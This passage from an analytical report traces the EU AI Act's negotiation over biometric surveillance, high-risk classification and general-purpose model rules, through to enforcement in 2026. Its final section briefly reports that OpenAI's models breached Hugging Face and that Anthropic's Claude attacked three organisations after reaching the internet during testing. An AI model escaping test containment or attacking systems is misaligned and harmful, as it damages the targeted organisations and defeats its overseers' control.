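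That comparison was good because the exception for recordings depended on a serious crime, and a child can be in danger before anyone knows whether a crime has taken place. The 76% figure is weaker support. It shows that speed matters in a small number of terrible cases, but not that live face recognition would have found the children. Neither Lenaers nor the foundation gave an example of it finding a child.

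Opponents replied that a targeted search still scans everyone. Patrick Breyer pointed out that so many people are wanted under judicial warrants at any time that the police could always find a reason to keep the cameras running. He also cited false-alarm rates as high as 99%. Such a rate is possible even with a fairly accurate system, because wanted people are rare. If cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and wrongly flag 1% of the others, they produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

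Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, told the European Parliament about eight American soldiers who had evaded an AI detection system by somersaulting, hiding under boxes or dressing as a tree, but that system was detecting people, not matching faces. Marcel Kolaja, of the Czech Pirate Party, made a stronger point by asking colleagues to imagine the worst politician in their country controlling the cameras, a problem that greater accuracy would make worse. Opposition also came from the right, where Rob Rooken of the conservative ECR group warned that exceptions for terrorists and missing children would gradually spread to other suspects. He opposed identification from recordings as well.

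Amnesty International (2023) took the firmest position, arguing that "no fixes, technical or otherwise" could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. On that view, judicial authorisation does not help, though the EPP and most governments thought it did.

### The December deal and Article 5

The Council's position was further from Parliament's than the Commission's had been. EDRi says it had wider exceptions and weaker safeguards, although Austria and Germany openly disagreed with it. Akin Gump's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023) reports that in September Benifei named biometric surveillance and copyright as the two largest unresolved issues, while France and other states sought a national security exemption. In December the negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models first. According to PYMNTS, they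 were still divided over live face-scanning when they paused after a night of talks, and Parliament returned with a list of demands.

The deal brought the exceptions back. Article 5 of the final law bans the police from using live remote identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
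- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

These are close to the purposes Parliament rejected in June. The list of offences is shorter than the Commission's but still includes environmental crime.

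Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the time, place and people covered. In urgent cases they can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. They also cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

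Under Article 5, police may use the technology only if their member state has passed a law allowing it for some or all of the three purposes. Member states may also set stricter rules. The prohibition no longer covers private users, who are instead subject to the EU's data-protection law.

The final law replaced Parliament's ban on biometric identification in recordings with the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Police searching for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The published law refers to criminal offences in general, although Biometric Update described the December deal as limiting such searches to serious crimes. The law forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime,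 the threat of a crime or a missing person.

Parliament kept more of its other biometric bans. It announced in December that the deal prohibited the untargeted scraping of facial images and biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics. The ban on emotion recognition remained for workplaces and schools, but not for police and border guards. The law also excludes AI used solely for national security, an exemption Access Now had opposed.

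MaltaToday's *AI* called the result a climbdown by MEPs and reported Amnesty's criticism that the law did not ban public mass surveillance. The legislators said the law would keep AI safe and protect fundamental rights. On live identification, "climbdown" is fair. Few MEPs thought this a reason to reject the law, and the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

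The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. In March, Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing police to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Digital-rights groups argued that this breached Article 5. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the 16 listed, so live identification would be unlawful. If the police instead compare images from recordings afterwards, the looser rules apply rather than Article 5. The dispute therefore depends partly on how long a delay can be before identification stops being "real-time", a definition the European Parliament had tried to tighten.

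### Who decides whether a system is high-risk?

Under the Commission's proposal, an AI system intended for a use on the high-risk list was automatically high-risk. Parliament and the Council each added a filter, and Parliament's was the significant-risk test. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, told Parliament that leaving decisions about workers' fate to AI would always be high-risk. The plenary kept the filter, and Access Now called it a loophole that the negotiators had to close.

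In September 2023, more than 100 organisations issued a joint statement asking the negotiators to return to the Commission's automatic rule. They objected that a company would decide whether the law's main duties applied to it, and warned of legal uncertainty. In October, Parliament's own legal service advised that the filter then under negotiation conflicted with the Act's aim of addressing the risks of such systems and would create legal uncertainty.

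The negotiators kept a filter but defined it more closely. Under Article 6 of the law as adopted in 2024, a listed system can avoid high-risk status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Software that converts job applications into a standard format could therefore be exempt, while software that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not.

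The provider still makes the initial judgement. It must document its reasons and register the system, but Parliament's notification requirement is gone. This is close to what Microsoft requested in autumn 2023. Authorities can later reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

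## What happened to Article 28b in the trilogues?

The negotiators agreed in principle on the high-risk filter in late October 2023. Two weeks later, a dispute over foundation models nearly ended the talks. The final law sets binding requirements for developers of general-purpose models, but most of the demanding duties apply only to the largest models.

### From one set of duties to two tiers

European companies objected to Article 28b within weeks of Parliament's vote. About 150 of them signed an open letter that warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the initiators included René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was then advising the AI start-up Mistral.

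Opinions on the burden of compliance differed widely. The law firm Fieldfisher wrote in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that models such as GPT-3 would probably have to leave the market immediately if the May draft were already law. The legal scholar Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, cites a later estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would cost roughly 1% of the development budget for a model somewhat less powerful than GPT-4. Both could be right, since a company that is far from compliance can still comply cheaply. But if the estimate is roughly correct, the letter exaggerated the compliance costs.

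The US non-paper of August, with its request for only "sufficiently" independent experts, would have softened Article 28b without removing it.

By October the negotiators were considering a compromise that would tier the rules by how capable a model was. On 17 October the press reported a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose developers would face regular outside vetting and independent audits. The Future Society expected about ten providers to fall into it. After the trilogue of 24 October, agreement looked likely. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) points out that Parliament had by then given up its plan to put the same duties on every foundation model, so it made this concession before member states openly revolted in November.

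Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a draft on 5 November. Under the draft, all providers would have to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Those with the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The institutions still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

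### The breakdown and the three governments' non-paper

The plan collapsed at a technical meeting on 9 November (10 November by some accounts). France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint non-paper. *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer Technology, reports that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would write model cards, short documents describing a model's workings, capabilities and limits. A governance body could help with guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. According to Euractiv (2023), the governments would consider them only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment.

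The governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Google had made essentially the same argument in 2022. The governments also had an industrial motive. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that regulating applications was necessary "to play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, said the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in a technical and legal field that nobody had yet defined.

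Brantner's reason was the better one. Parliament had conceded in its recitals that methods for auditing foundation models were immature. That is a good reason to leave the technical detail to a code that experts can revise, but it is not a reason to exempt developers who ignore the code from penalties.

An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis argued that the non-paper would shift costs to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt the models. He also said it had no external check or sanctioning mechanism, which is a little unfair because it included a governance body and allowed for possible sanctions later. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that dropping foundation models from the law would be seen as "a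 historic failure".

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the Microsoft allegation

Mistral started in spring 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had about 20 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department within little more than two months of the company's creation. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also had dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. This is evidence of access, but the quoted remark does not mention the AI Act.

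In 2022, while still in government, Cédric O called for "more regulation". A year later he wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European large language models. His new role is an obvious explanation, but the proposal had also changed from the Commission's original draft, which had almost no duties for model developers. O also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI, alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, and some senators criticised his position as a conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no finding that he broke the restriction.

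The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat in August. In papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government took the same position, but Google and Microsoft had also taken it, so the papers cannot establish where the government got its position.

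In February 2024 Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment by Microsoft. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

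Corporate Europe Observatory repeats this allegation but cites no document showing such an arrangement and gives no reply from either company. Companies can want the same outcome without coordinating. Microsoft's October paper had accepted rules for the most capable models, which would have covered its partner OpenAI and probably spared Mistral, whereas the three governments allied with Mistral opposed binding rules for any model.

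### The Commission's compromise and the December deal

On 19 November the Commission proposed a text that borrowed from both sides, keeping the tiers and adopting the model cards. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and added extra monitoring for models with systemic risk, initially measured by computing power. Non-binding codes of practice would help companies comply. Taylor Wessing notes that the text did not mention sanctions. The three institutions discussed it two days later, and it became the new basis for the talks.

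The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and reached a deal on the whole law shortly before midnight on 8 December. They restored the sanctions and set the maximum fine for a model provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, higher than the €10 million or 2% in Parliament's text.

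### The 10^25 threshold

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. A developer can estimate this total by multiplying the number of operations its chips perform per second by the training time in seconds. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

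According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators debated training-compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOPs. The one they chose covered very few models at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4, and Hacker thought it might also cover Google's Gemini and one or two others, so Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models were almost certainly below it. Hacker wanted 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

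Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train smaller models that outperform larger ones. The law partly allows for this. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can change the threshold and designate further models based on criteria it lists, such as their capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

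### Article 28b and the final law compared

*Article 53* (European Commission, consolidated text from July 2026) contains the main duties for all general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The duties in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) apply only to models with systemic risk. Annex XI specifies the technical documentation (reproduced in Better Regulation, 2024).

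| Article 28b, June 2023 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models only |
| Involve independent experts | Describe any external adversarial testing (Annex XI) | Reduced to documentation, for systemic-risk models |
| Use suitable data and check it for bias | Describe data selection and bias checks (Annex XI) | Reduced to documentation |
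| Test performance, safety and cybersecurity | Evaluate and secure the model (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models only |
| Ensure interpretability and corrigibility | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Apply energy standards and log consumption | Document known or estimated energy use (Annex XI) | Reduced to documentation |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Same duty (Article 53) | Kept, with an open-source exemption |
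| Run a quality management system | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Register the model in an EU database | Notify the Commission (Article 52) | Systemic-risk models only |
| Tell people that content is machine-made | Also mark it in machine-readable form (Article 50) | Widened |
| Build in safeguards against illegal output | No separate duty | Dropped, though it can count as a systemic risk |
| Summarise copyrighted training data (generative models) | Summarise all training content (Article 53) | Widened to all models |
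| Open-source models fully covered | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk | Narrowed |

The law also added duties that Article 28b lacked. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, and all providers, including those of open-source models, must have a copyright policy.

Dropping registration mattered because the form would have put a model's computing power and data sources in an EU database. Annex XI still requires much of this information, but the provider only has to give it to the authorities on request. The Commission has since consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

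Hacker called the minimum for ordinary models "extremely toothless". He is most convincing on cybersecurity, since a weakness in a model can spread to every product built on it, and the firms downstream may be unable to fix it. He also argued that developers should not openly publish even fairly powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The legislators gave open-source developers lighter duties than Parliament had proposed.

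### Did Parliament win?

Agence Europe concluded right after the deal that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that most of Parliament's binding obligations "were deleted" and that only transparency rules remained for models below the threshold.

They judged the outcome against different baselines. Parliament did well compared with the non-paper, because the law has binding duties, fines and a central enforcer, but it lost a lot compared with Article 28b. The developer of a model below the 10^25 threshold has to document it, much as the three governments proposed with their model cards, but has no general duty to make it safer. Corporate Europe Observatory's description is the more accurate one for these developers, but it goes too far for the largest models, because the requirements for testing,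 risk mitigation and cybersecurity survived.

Palaskas, in *General-Purpose AI regulation*, reports a preliminary finding, based partly on interviews and a survey, that Parliament "successfully negotiated the definition" of general-purpose AI. The wording of the final definition suggests a more mixed origin. In AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), it refers to a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which is very close to a definition that Taylor Wessing attributes to the Council in autumn 2023.

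### The code of practice and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those that do not sign it must show compliance in another adequate way. Companies also lobbied over the code's content.

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code of practice in September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Civil-society groups, publishers and small firms mostly had to upvote questions with emojis on an online platform. The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. A Commission spokesperson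 denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, although there is an ordinary reason to consult the providers, since they have to apply the code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

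In 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the duties for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Some systems already on the market also got until 2 December 2026 to meet the watermarking rules. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 53. The Article 53 duties, which nearly kept the law from passing in 2023, are therefore in force well before most of the high-risk rules that were the law's original focus.

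### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

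OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

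Legal experts question whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". The companies' models reached real systems, though not as part of a planned real-world test. It may also matter whether a model was already on the market, because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from development as well as use.
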